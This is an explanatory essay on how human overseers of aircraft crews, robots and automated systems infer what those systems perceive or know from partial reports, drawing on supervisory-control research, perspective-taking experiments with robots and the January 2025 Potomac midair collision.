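# How human overseers infer what a monitored system can perceive or know from partial reports

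## What an overseer must infer, and from what evidence

People who oversee aircraft, driverless vehicles, robots and industrial plants seldom have direct access to what those systems sense, so they infer it from reports. For example, an airport tower controller radios a helicopter crew that an airliner is approaching and asks whether they have it in sight, and the crew says yes. The controller cannot see out of the cockpit window, and the radar screen does not show where the crew is looking. The controller has to judge from a few words whether the crew has found the airliner or is looking at other lights. A controller had to make this judgment shortly before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in January 2025.

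Engineers call the general form of this work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it as work in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. The term comes from an analogy with managing human staff, so it also applies fairly easily to a controller overseeing a crew. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on the same kind of work, compares the machine to "a talented assistant" and says that an operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether to intervene.

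That estimate is hard to make because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. A supervisor may be unable to tell from the control room whether the machine is correcting itself against new readings from its surroundings or only running a stored sequence of commands. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work with AI systems, lists "the information known by the system" among the things an overseer needs to be aware of.

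### From the world to the overseer's belief

Four links connect an event to an overseer's belief that the system knows about it. The event has to reach a sensor, the sensor's reading has to change the system's internal state, part of that state has to go into a report, and the overseer has to take in and interpret the report. Any link can lose information or replace it with something false.

Whether an event reaches a sensor depends on sensory access, which is what the sensor can register from its current position and in its current condition. A wall, a door post, fog, distance or a dirty lens can each prevent this access. Later processing cannot recover what the sensor never received, although the same fact may still arrive another way, such as by radio call.

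At the link from sensor to internal state, the usual danger is an old value. *Leveraging Systems and Control Theory for Social Robotics* (2025) gives a compact rule for this, as part of a model that lets a robot keep track of what a person perceives. Let u(k) be the true value of some item at time step k, and y(k) the value the person holds. Then

y(k) = u(k) if the person captures the item at step k, and y(k) = y(k − 1) if not.

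A person who loses sight of an object continues to believe it is where they last saw it. Tracking software can similarly keep an object on the map after the camera has lost it. A system that loses access to information is therefore left with an outdated answer more often than with no answer, and in a report the outdated answer can look exactly like a current one.

The report then leaves out some of what the system holds. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, imagine a cost-cutting designer who reasons that an aircraft's wheels are either up or down and so fits a single "wheels up" indicator. When the indicator is off, the wheels may be down and locked, which is safe for landing, or still moving, which is not. The pilot cannot tell which from the indicator, even though it is accurate. Output can also look normal during a failure. Bainbridge (1983),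 in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control.

Finally, what overseers can infer depends on their own attention and memory, which Endsley and Rodgers (1997) measured in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*. Twenty working controllers watched replays of 14 incidents in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. The screen went blank twice in each replay, and the controllers marked on an empty map every aircraft they knew of. On average they marked 67.1% of the aircraft that had been on the display, and the share fell as traffic increased. For the aircraft they did mark, they gave the numerical part of the call sign correctly only 38.4% of the time. Yet they identified 86.2% of the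 pairs that had lost or were about to lose separation, so they seem to have focused on the aircraft that mattered most. They were watching traffic that someone else had handled, and controllers actively managing traffic may well retain more.

### Sensing, registering and understanding

Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction where a police officer is holding up a hand. A remote overseer who wonders whether the car "has seen" the officer may be asking whether the cameras had a clear view of the officer, whether the software detected a person there, or whether it classified the raised hand as an order to stop. The software can detect the officer without recognizing the order, in which case the overseer's screen may show a box around the officer while the car drives on.

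Saying that such a car knows something means only that it holds information that can guide what it does next, whether or not it has experiences. Moses and Shamo define this precisely as an agent's local state, which is all the information available to it when it determines its next action. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, call what a robot perceives and knows about the current situation its perceptual beliefs. They explain why these beliefs should matter to bystanders as well as engineers. Someone who assumes that a moving robot knows they are there will expect it to avoid them, and that prediction will be wrong if the robot does not know.

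Human factors research has a closely related scheme for people. Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which Endsley and Rodgers quote, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A controller at Level 1 knows that two aircraft are at the same altitude, at Level 2 that their paths conflict, and at Level 3 roughly when they will meet. Endsley classes failures of understanding as Level 2 errors. Her list of Level 1 errors separates data that were never available from data that the person failed to observe, misread or forgot, which is the same distinction as the one between what a system could sense and what it registered.

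In supervisory control, the scheme applies to both the overseer and the monitored person or machine. The overseer has awareness of the situation, and that situation includes the other's awareness, or its machine equivalent. Research on unmanned aircraft further divides awareness by who holds it and whom it is about.

Reports seldom answer all three questions about the police officer, so overseers infer the rest from a mental model of how the system senses, decides and acts. Moses and Shamo derive an operator's knowledge from explicit knowledge, which the operator reads off the interface, and from inferences the operator has learned to make, such as that an aircraft is not ready to land if its flaps are not fully extended on final approach. They limit the operator to one round of such inferences at any moment because, in the standard logic of knowledge, people know every consequence of what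 they know, and no human operator comes close to that.

What the operator infers must be sound, meaning that it is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system has entered an unacceptable state. A lone "wheels up" indicator fails on adequacy. A broken warning light for low brake fluid fails on soundness, because it stays dark while the fluid runs out and the driver draws a false conclusion. Even when the light works, a driver who sees it off cannot tell a sealed system from a leaking one whose fluid has not yet fallen to the critical level.

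An operator's mental model of a system can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Sheridan and Hennessy report that operators often cannot describe their own model, and that what they do may contradict what they say. Even the designer's model may not match the machine. One remedy they suggest is to have operators forecast, as probabilities, how the system will respond to each possible action, and then compare the forecasts with what happens. An operator whose confident forecasts keep failing needs better information or training. In *Automation*, a short later statement, Sheridan still called the art of inferring people's mental models "very primitive". When a system learns, an operator's accurate model of it can go out of date through no fault of the operator. The National Academies expect this to put considerable strain on overseers.

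Bainbridge explains why an overseer usually cannot avoid inference by checking the machine's perception directly. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, no one can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Watching for rare faults does not work well either, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens.

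### Inferring knowledge and inferring ignorance

When one agent judges what another knows, it relies mostly on two inferences: that the other agent knows the facts it had access to, and that it doesn't know the facts it had no access to. Davis, in *Inferring Ignorance from the Locality of Visual Perception* (1988), set out the logic behind both so that an intelligent machine could reason this way. In one of his test cases, Judy sees Sharon standing in front of a bus and facing it, and should conclude that Sharon knows the bus is there. In another, Steve walks across a closed, windowless room while Claire is outside, and the theory should imply that Claire does not know he has crossed it.

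Davis uses a standard definition of knowledge, in which an agent knows a fact exactly when the fact holds in every state of the world consistent with the agent's information. He adds two axioms about perception. The first is that an agent knows whatever it perceives. The second is that an agent cannot know that a course of events did not happen if it is physically possible and consistent with everything the agent has perceived so far.

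His proof of a version of the Claire case shows how the second of these axioms works. An object is behind a wall, in a region that Claire cannot see and that nothing else enters. The proof constructs two histories, one in which the object stays still and one in which it moves within the region. In both, everything else in the world does what it actually did. Both histories are physically possible because nothing touches the object, and both would look identical to Claire. She cannot rule out either, so she does not know whether the object moved.

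The conclusion about Sharon is less secure than it looks, because Davis's theory assumes that agents perceive everything in their unobstructed line of sight and never forget. With real observers, an overseer needs some basis for assuming that they paid attention, and often they did not. Endsley and Rodgers summarise an earlier study of 33 incidents involving air traffic controllers, taken from a voluntary reporting system. Of the errors in awareness, 69% were at Level 1, 19% at Level 2 and 12% at Level 3. Of the Level 1 errors, just over half were failures to monitor or observe the data, most often because of distraction. A further 18.2% were due to forgetting, and only 18.2% occurred because the needed data were unavailable. Voluntary reports are not a fair sample of all errors, and the proportions for machines will surely differ. But in these incidents, an overseer who assumed that controllers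 knew whatever was in front of them would have been wrong far more often than right.

An overseer who knows a sensor's limits can more safely infer that the system is unaware of something than that it is aware of it. The system cannot register what the sensor cannot detect, and even when something is within the sensor's range, the system must still register it, retain it and classify it correctly. An engineer who knows that a parked lorry blocks a camera's view can be confident that the camera has not picked up the child behind it. If the engineer then learns that the child has stepped into view, they know only that the camera could now pick the child up.

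The inference is no longer safe if the overseer is mistaken about the sensor. If Claire had a radar that worked through plaster, the two histories would no longer look alike to her. The inference also fails if the system can learn the fact some other way. Davis deliberately left out learning from signs such as writing, and his agents cannot hear. But a helicopter crew that cannot see an airliner may still know about it from the radio, and a car may have the child's position from another vehicle.

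Davis thought the axiom behind the ignorance inference was too strong. Taken literally, it implies that a man alone in a room with a table can never know that there isn't a swarm of bees hidden behind it, since the bees are physically possible and he has seen nothing to exclude them. People know many such things by plausible reasoning. Davis concluded that the inference from seeing to knowing matters more in most practical problems, and that it may be best to drop the ignorance axiom or restrict its scope. For an overseer, restricting it is better. An overseer can reasonably infer that a system doesn't know a particular, contingent fact, such as what is behind this lorry now, after checking that no other channel carries it.

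Both patterns appear almost unchanged in recent software. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that uses language models to infer what the characters in a story believe, includes an instruction that if a character perceives a change in an object's state, the character's belief very likely matches the change. Under the same instruction, the belief very likely does not match if the character does not perceive the change or the story leaves this unclear. Treating unclear cases as unperceived is defensible for stories, because narrators tend to mention what matters. In a control room, though, having no evidence that a sensor was working is different from having evidence that it was not.

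In unclear cases, an overseer's assumption should depend on the consequences of each possible mistake. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that follows a person around a house, estimates from their location and pose which objects they are aware of, and tells them about relevant ones they have missed. If the robot wrongly assumes the person is unaware of an object, it makes a redundant remark, but if it wrongly assumes they are aware, they go without information they needed. Overseers of machines usually face a similar imbalance, but constant doubt also causes problems. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators who distrust a system may spend much more time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point prefer to do the job themselves.

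### How much a report is worth

Access gives the overseer a starting estimate, which a report then shifts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines the size of the shift. In the example of the controller and the helicopter crew, suppose purely for illustration that a crew has a 0.6 probability of seeing the right aircraft, given the light, the distance and the traffic. Suppose also that a crew that sees it says so 98% of the time. How much such a report should raise the controller's estimate then depends on how often crews that do not see the right aircraft say that they do.

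If they say so 5% of the time, the probability that a crew reporting the aircraft in sight really sees it is

(0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.588 / 0.608 ≈ 0.97.

If they say so 50% of the time, the calculation becomes

(0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.50) = 0.588 / 0.788 ≈ 0.75.

The words on the radio are the same in both cases, and crews that do see the aircraft are equally reliable. But out of 1,000 such exchanges, the controller would hear 20 mistaken reports in the first case and 200 in the second.

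The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the crew sees the aircraft divided by its probability if the crew does not. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6 in the first case and 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96 in the second. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio to give the odds after it. Odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, become 29.4 in the first case and 2.94 in the second. A report with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however confident it sounded.

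The conclusion still depends on the prior probability. If haze or glare cut the prior to 0.3, the stronger report would raise the probability to about 0.89, but the weaker one would raise it only to about 0.46, so a crew that gave the weaker report of having the aircraft in sight would more likely than not be wrong. Asking again may help less than it seems to, because the likelihood ratios multiply only if the two answers are independent, and a crew that has fixed on the wrong aircraft will probably give the same answer twice.

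When a crew does not claim to see the aircraft, the probability that the crew sees it falls from the initial 0.6 to about 0.03 in the first version and 0.06 in the second. So when crews say "in sight" too readily, a "no" deserves far more weight than a "yes".

How often crews report seeing the right aircraft when they do not is the most important rate to know and the hardest to obtain. After most mistaken reports, the two aircraft still pass at a safe distance, and the controller never learns of the mistake. Overseers therefore estimate this rate largely from a mental model of the crew or machine and a guess about what it can see.

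## How people guess what a machine can see and hear

Overseers often have to judge what a machine has perceived when it has reported nothing. For example, a warehouse worker who steps into the path of a wheeled robot cannot ask whether it has detected them. The worker can guess from their own view of the aisle, what a person in the robot's place would notice, how the robot looks and what it just did. These are all poor substitutes for knowing where the sensors are and what they respond to, but few people who share a space with a robot know that.

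People often turn such cues into predictions by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. The worker reasons that the robot wants to reach the loading bay and knows someone is in the way, so it will steer around them. The worker can reason this way without thinking that the robot has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke drew that distinction in a 2019 paper because discussions of robots tend to confuse the intentional stance with related ideas such as theory of mind, the general ability to attribute mental states to others.

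The prediction will be good only if the worker is right about what the robot believes. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), Thellman and Ziemke argue that people cannot make sense of a robot's behaviour unless they can reliably tell what it knows from its senses, and that most people who deal with robots do not understand those senses well enough. The problem also affects explanations. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf point out that a robot has to refer to objects in terms that let a person pick them out. If it announces that it stopped for "obstacle 14", the person still does not know what it detected.

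It is easier to guess what other people can see and hear, because their senses are roughly like one's own. Robots vary much more. One robot may detect things through a material that people cannot see through, another may fail to recognise a sound that any person would, and the two may look alike. This makes it hard to predict when a robot's perception will differ from a person's, and harder to predict how it will differ.

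### Human senses as a template

Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested how people infer what a machine can perceive, in what they describe as the first systematic study of the question. They ran four experiments with a total of 155 participants, adapting the false-belief task, a standard method in child psychology. In this task, an object moves while a character cannot see it, and the participant has to predict where the character will think it is.

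The character here was Pepper, a humanoid robot with a head and two arms. Participants watched a video in which a ball went into one of two baskets in front of Pepper. Someone then pulled a curtain between the robot and the baskets, and an experimenter silently moved the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball was, Pepper pointed with one arm. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of the arms before Pepper pointed. A glance at the arm nearer the ball's old basket meant that the participant thought the robot had missed the move. A practice trial suggested that the method worked, because 20 of the 22 anticipatory looks went to the arm that a robot with sight would use.

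Thirty people saw a version with a blackout curtain. The tracker recorded 13 looks, and 11 went to the old basket, so most of these participants assumed that the robot could not see through the cloth. Another 30 people saw a version with a clear shower curtain, through which a human could easily have followed the ball. In this version, 4 looks went to the old basket and 6 to the new one, which is close to chance.

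Thellman and Ziemke call the general pattern anthropocentric, meaning people assume robots have senses like their own. The blackout result fits that description. The clear-curtain result fits it less well, because people who judged Pepper only by their own senses should have expected it to see the ball move. They may have been readier to assume the robot had human limits than human abilities, which would be sensible caution, but ten looks are too few to establish that.

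Participants in the study made an anticipatory look in only 38% of trials on average, with a range of 27% to 53%. Thellman and Ziemke had planned for groups of 30 but ended up with a median of 12 usable looks per trial, enough to detect only large effects. They acknowledge that the even split in the clear-curtain condition could be due to low statistical power. Participants who made no anticipatory look may have had no expectation, or may have had one without moving their eyes, so the results describe only those who showed a prediction.

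The robot in the videos, Pepper, also had no working vision, so no prediction could be right or wrong about what it really saw. The conclusion that non-human vision is harder to track depends on supposing that Pepper could see through the cloth, in which case 11 of the 13 looks would have been wrong. But people would also mispredict a robot with any other ability they had good reason not to expect. A robot with human-like sight would not have been easy to predict either, since only 6 of the 10 looks in the clear-curtain condition would have been correct.

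The second experiment tested hearing. Another 30 people watched the blackout version, but this time the containers made distinctive noises when someone opened them or dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain who had learned each container's noises could have followed the ball by ear. Under the experiment's key, a look to the left meant that the participant thought the robot had not heard the move, and a look to the right meant that it had. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight recorded looks went left, yet they conclude that participants assumed the robot could hear.

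Those two statements conflict under the key. The discussion repeats the conclusion and treats it as evidence that human-centred assumptions are strong, so the word "left" is more likely to be the mistake. If the looks did go left, then participants thought the robot could make nothing of the sounds, which reverses the finding and removes the study's best evidence that people credit robots with sophisticated human abilities. The experiment should carry little weight until someone checks the data, which are online.

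Thellman and Ziemke expect their results to hold for other robots and for live encounters. They cite a meta-analysis of false-belief research in which it made little difference whether the character was a puppet, a drawing, a person on video or a person in the room. But that research is mostly about how children come to understand false beliefs, and its characters all represent beings with ordinary senses, so it gives little reason to expect adults to treat a camera on a pole, or a car, as they treated the robot Pepper.

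### When the observer knows too much

A person watching a machine usually watches the scene too, and may know things about it that the machine does not. Even if they judge its sensors correctly, they may assume it knows what they know. People who know a fact tend to overestimate how likely others are to know it or act on it, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

Birch and Bloom published the best-known test on adults in 2007. A girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants give the percentage chance that Vicki will look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 34% on average, while those who knew only that the violin had moved to "another container" gave the red one 23%. Vicki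 knows the same thing in both cases, so the 11-point gap seems to come from what the participants knew.

Later work found a smaller gap. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people and put the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. In their largest run, with about 300 people in each condition, the two averages were 22% and 17%. They also questioned whether the task isolates egocentrism. In two of the seven runs, people rated the red container higher when they knew the violin was in the purple one than when they did not know where it was. Bias from private knowledge would not produce that result. Samuel, Legg and colleagues, in *The unreliability of egocentric bias*, found the bias inconsistent in a different hiding task.

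The most useful of these studies for overseers of machines is Farrar and Ostojić's *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (2018), which tested whether people project less of their own knowledge onto creatures unlike themselves. The characters were a person from the participants' own ethnic group, a person from another group, and a dog, each looking for a ball that someone had moved. In the first experiment, with 283 people, knowing the ball's true location raised the average rating for that location from 31% to 45% when the character was the dog.

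But a dog might be able to smell the ball, which would make the higher rating reasonable. Farrar and Ostojić therefore changed the story to put the character out in the garden, where it had to tap or scratch at one of four windows with the containers behind them. The effect for the dog disappeared with 281 people (33% against 34%) but returned with 744 (32% against 42%), when it was about as large as the effect for a person from the participants' own group (28% against 41%). Across all three experiments, the bias was not reliably weaker for unfamiliar characters.

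The problem with the dog's nose would arise with any machine. A supervisor who says that a robot probably knows about the person behind the pallets may be projecting what they can see from their own position, or may have good reason to think that the robot has radar. To find out which, one would have to compare supervisors who know about the person with supervisors who do not, as these experiments did.

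People make bigger mistakes when they have to act on another person's viewpoint than when they estimate percentages at leisure. In the director task, a "director" tells a participant to move objects around a set of shelves. The director is on the other side of the shelves and cannot see into some of the slots. For example, the director may ask for the small ball when the smallest ball is in a slot that only the participant can see. The participant should take the smallest ball that the director can see, but participants often reach for the one hidden from the director.

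Making the director's ignorance more obvious does not seem to help much. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes how Keysar and colleagues had participants hide the competing object in an opaque bag themselves, swap roles with the director during practice, and work with a director who held a false belief about the hidden object. None of this reduced the errors. The tendency is also not limited to one culture, since *Perspective-taking across cultures* found Taiwanese adults as egocentric as British ones.

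Following a simple rule may work better than trying to imagine what someone else can see. *Error rate on the director's task* compared participants who had to work out what the director could see with participants who followed a rule. The first group made egocentric errors on 15.8% of trials, and the second on 3.1%. In a version that depended on how things looked to the director, the rate was 10.0%. By analogy, an overseer who has learned to treat everything behind the loading ramp as undetected might make fewer mistakes than one who tries each time to picture the view from the robot's camera. However, nobody in these studies was overseeing a robot, and a fixed rule will lead to mistakes if the sensor map it is based on is wrong.

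### Whether people take a robot's point of view

An overseer who tries to picture the robot's view is doing what psychologists call visual perspective taking. Researchers distinguish judging what another agent can see from judging how it looks to that agent. Much of the recent work on robots concerns the first judgement, which is simpler.

Blech, Lembcke and colleagues (2025), in *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars*, showed people a room with up to three black discs on its side walls and a figure in the middle, facing one wall. The figure was either a human or a robot with a box-shaped body on wheels, arm-like limbs and a head that clearly showed where it was looking. A prompt told participants to take either their own view or the figure's, and they pressed a key to indicate whether a given number matched the number of discs visible from that view. The two views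 differed when some discs were behind the figure.

In the first experiment, with 120 people, differing views between the participant and the figure raised the average response time from 791 to 861 milliseconds and the error rate from 2.9% to 7.8%. Participants had particular difficulty when they had to report what the figure could see, because the discs visible only to them interfered. This interference slowed responses by 0.99 standard deviations for the robot and 0.71 for the human. The figure's view also interfered when participants reported what they could see themselves, but less, by 0.17 standard deviations for the robot and 0.43 for the human. A second experiment, with 113 people and a female figure, again found interference in both directions. Across the two experiments, the human's view did not interfere significantly more than the robot's.

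An earlier study by Xiao and colleagues had reported such an intrusion from human figures but not from robots. Blech and colleagues tried to replicate this result and could not. Their failure supports the idea that a figure facing a wall may simply draw attention to that wall, as an arrow would, without the observer thinking about what the figure sees. If so, a person can quickly notice where a robot points its head and still have no idea what it detects.

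Other results on robots conflict. Berio's conference talk *Try to see it my way* contrasts a study that found no sign that people track which object a robot sees with another that found they track how the object looks to it. Zhao and Malle explain positive findings with the mere-appearance hypothesis, that a human-like look is enough to trigger perspective taking. Ye and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that human-like movement and membership of the observer's own group also matter. In *Good to see you R2-D2*, Hu, Xu and colleagues led people to take the perspective of non-human agents by giving the agents a human-like gaze and reach. *Humans take the visuospatial perspective of robots and objects* (Wahn and Wiese, 2025) extends the effect to objects that merely imply someone's presence.

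If appearance decides whether people adopt a machine's viewpoint, it is a bad guide for an overseer. A designer can give a robot large eyes that contain no cameras and put its working sensors in its base. A machine with cameras on every side has no direction of gaze, and people who infer one from the shape of its head will think it cannot see things that it can detect. This problem could not arise in the disc experiments, because the instructions established that the robot saw whatever it faced.

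### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

People sometimes assume that a robot knows what they intend as well as what is around it. If a worker assumes that a robot knows she is trying to get past, she is attributing to it a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's mind.

Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, looked for such attributions in an online study of 155 people, a different group from the 155 in the eye-tracking experiments. Participants watched a video in which a Pepper robot kept track of a ball under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted it and moved the ball. After two such moves, 19% of participants, or about 29 people, predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers interpret this prediction as an implicit belief that the robot had realised what the person was doing. Thellman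 and de Graaf add that these participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from a robot in a later bargaining game. They regard the attribution as a mistake, since robots arguably act on beliefs about objects and have no working model of other minds.

The same prediction could have simpler causes. Participants knew where the ball was, and the curse of knowledge would push some of them towards the true location. Others may have assumed that the robot had a sensor that kept working when it looked away. The link with the bargaining game suggests that participants' ideas about the robot's mind played a part, but 29 people is a small sample to support either explanation.

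Seeing the robot find the ball affected how participants rated its ability to reason about other minds, but not how they played the later game. The implicit predictions affected how participants played but not their ratings. What overseers say a machine knows may therefore be a weak guide to how they will behave around it.

### What people learn from watching and from being told

A machine's behaviour is better evidence than its face of what it can sense. The third of the 2020 experiments measured how quickly people learn from such behaviour. Participants in the two curtain conditions watched five trials in which Thellman and Ziemke made the robot defy human expectations. The robot always pointed to the correct basket with the blackout curtain, as if it could see through the cloth, and always failed with the clear one. On the first trial, before anyone had seen the robot respond to a hidden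 move, 26% of the 23 recorded looks were correct. Over the next four trials, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% were correct, with 20 to 26 looks recorded in each.

Most of the improvement came after a single observation, but it is less clear what people had learned. The ball moved from left to right on one trial and from right to left on the next, so the robot alternated arms too. A participant could have spotted the alternation, or adopted the rule that this robot always points to the ball, without forming any view about what the robot could see. Such a rule would not help with a different obstacle or task.

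People can also infer too much from one display of competence. In the first experiment of *Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (2025), participants rated small vehicle-like robots whose movements either did or did not suggest social sensitivity. Participants who saw the socially sensitive movements also rated the robot higher on learning, sharing attention and helping, which the experimenters had not set out to show. Similarly, a supervisor who watches a cart swerve around a colleague could come to trust it around a ladder or a glass door, which its sensors may handle differently.

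Thellman and Ziemke's fourth experiment tested the effect of telling people what a robot can sense. Before each of three trials, 32 people read a statement about the robot, for example that it could see through structures opaque to humans, or that it could not locate objects by sound. Another 33 people read nothing. The informed group made 24 correct looks out of 38 (63%) and the other group 16 out of 36 (44%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .106). The statement made a clear difference only in the blackout trial, where the gap was 42 percentage points (p = .020).

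Thellman and Ziemke call verbal information an inefficient tool and suggest that people's assumptions may have been strong enough to resist it. The data do not support a conclusion that strong. If the looks are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 4 points in the wrong direction to about 41 in the right one, so the briefing could have been useless or very good. The blackout trial also counts against the idea of stubborn assumptions, because the information helped most there, where the default assumption was strongest and, given the statement, wrong.

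Thinking longer will not reliably correct a first guess. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites recent findings in which people hesitated at first to credit a machine with a mind and became more willing with further thought. These findings contradict the common view that people start by seeing machines as human-like and correct this as they think.

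The more informative a machine's behaviour is, the more an overseer can count on adapting. The robot's behaviour in the curtain experiment was unusually informative. An observer might start with a 15% credence that the robot can see through a blackout curtain, roughly the share of looks in that condition that implied it could. If, for illustration, a robot with this ability points to the correct basket 95% of the time and a robot without it does so 10% of the time, one correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the observer's credence from 15% to about 63%.

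Everyday behaviour is seldom as informative as the curtain trial. A delivery robot that slows down near a pedestrian may have detected the pedestrian or the kerb, or may just have reached a slow stretch of its route. If each such event has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the observer needs about 24 independent events to learn as much as from one curtain trial. Behaviour is most informative when a machine that detects something acts visibly differently from one that misses it. Outside a laboratory, many of these cases are near misses or collisions, so an overseer who relies on experience alone may not discover a blind spot until it causes an accident.

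The quick learning in the third experiment is therefore not very reassuring about first encounters. Thellman and Ziemke expect people to need outside help at that stage, such as displays that show what a robot detects. A pedestrian may meet a given delivery robot only once, and drivers form expectations of an automated car before it has faced anything difficult. Professional overseers have longer to learn, but they may have to relearn almost everything after a new sensor, a software update or a move to an unfamiliar site.

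A machine might sometimes be able to detect that a newcomer has misjudged it. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot that stood still, wandered at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the character. People's paths gave some indication of which behaviour they expected, but inferences from movement alone were noisy.

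## What a controller learns from the words "traffic in sight"

A flight crew can report what it sees, so an air traffic controller's inference is usually easier than guessing what a robot perceives from the way it moves. But the standard report is only three words, "traffic in sight", and a controller who accepts it may stop keeping two aircraft a set distance apart and leave one crew to avoid the other aircraft by eye.

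### How visual separation works

This procedure is called visual separation. In one version, a tower controller watches both aircraft through the window and directs them. The other depends on a pilot's report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, prescribes the steps for both. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the January 2025 collision, includes these steps.

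When pilots are responsible for visual separation, the controller first issues a traffic advisory, which gives the other aircraft's position, direction and type and, unless obvious, what it is about to do. The crew looks for the aircraft and reports whether it is in sight. If it is, the controller instructs the crew to maintain visual separation. Crews can shorten the exchange by reporting the traffic in sight and requesting visual separation in one transmission, so the controller only has to approve. When the two aircraft are on converging courses, the controller must also tell the other crew about the traffic and say that visual separation is in use.

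While approved visual separation is in effect, there is no minimum distance between the aircraft, and the crew decides how close to pass. At Washington, the controller would otherwise have had to keep a helicopter and an airliner at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Those distances must still exist before and after visual separation. The crew must tell the controller if it loses sight of the other aircraft.

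The controller still has some duties, such as warning pilots whose radar targets look likely to merge and issuing a safety alert if aircraft come unsafely close. Controllers can easily forget this. In a 2022 bulletin on aircraft flying under visual rules, the FAA described a common belief among controllers that "the aircraft know about each other, so I have fulfilled my obligation".

For the handover to be safe, the crew must have found the right aircraft, understand where it is going and be able to keep it in view. When the crew reports "traffic in sight", the controller learns only that they have found something, and infers the rest.

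### The exchange over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk, call sign PAT25, was flying south along a published helicopter route past Reagan National Airport. Its pilot was on an annual evaluation flight with night vision goggles. An instructor beside her handled the radio, and a crew chief sat behind. American Airlines flight 5342, a type of regional jet that controllers call a CRJ, was approaching from the south with 64 people on board.

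The jet was lined up for runway 1, the main runway. To make room for departures, the controller asked the jet's crew to land on the shorter runway 33 instead, and they agreed. This meant leaving the line of arrivals, swinging out to the right and turning back towards the airport across the river, which took them across the helicopter's route.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ was just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, circling to runway 33. The helicopter's radio reception was poor, and its cockpit recorder captured the words "for runway three three" without "circling". The instructor replied that the crew had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation. The controller approved the request about eight seconds after he had begun the advisory. The two aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart.

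The controller then turned to other traffic. He was handling airplanes and helicopters together, and had 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision. He never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He said later that he had meant to, but expected the airliner to land before the helicopter reached its path.

A conflict alert, an automatic warning that two radar tracks may be converging, sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. With 20 seconds left, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor answered that the crew had the "aircraft in sight" and again requested visual separation, which the controller approved. The aircraft were then 0.84 nautical miles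 apart. They collided at a height of about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft.

### What the instructor had probably seen

The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the airliner when he first reported it in sight and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, about 3, 7.5, 11, 15 and 20 statute miles from the helicopter, and Flight 5342 was the second closest. From the helicopter, each was a point of light, and its type could not be seen.

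Investigators later watched arrivals through night vision goggles from a rooftop near where the helicopter had been at the time of the first advisory. They could see airplanes more than 16 miles away but found it hard to tell which was closest to the Wilson Bridge. An Army instructor testified that the brightest light is not always the nearest. The goggles therefore helped crews detect aircraft much more than they helped them tell one from another. This crew could use the bridge to choose among five lights, but it was an imprecise guide.

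Since the instructor died, the evidence about what he believed comes mostly from the cockpit recorder. He answered the advisory almost immediately. He never pointed the traffic out to the pilot, although the crew had discussed other nearby aircraft at length earlier in the flight. In the 47 seconds before the advisory, he had reported their position, coached the pilot on her pedals, told her to turn, corrected her altitude and called out a crane. The Board took the speed of his reply as a sign that it was automatic. Speed alone is weak evidence, because a crew already watching the arrivals could have answered just as fast.

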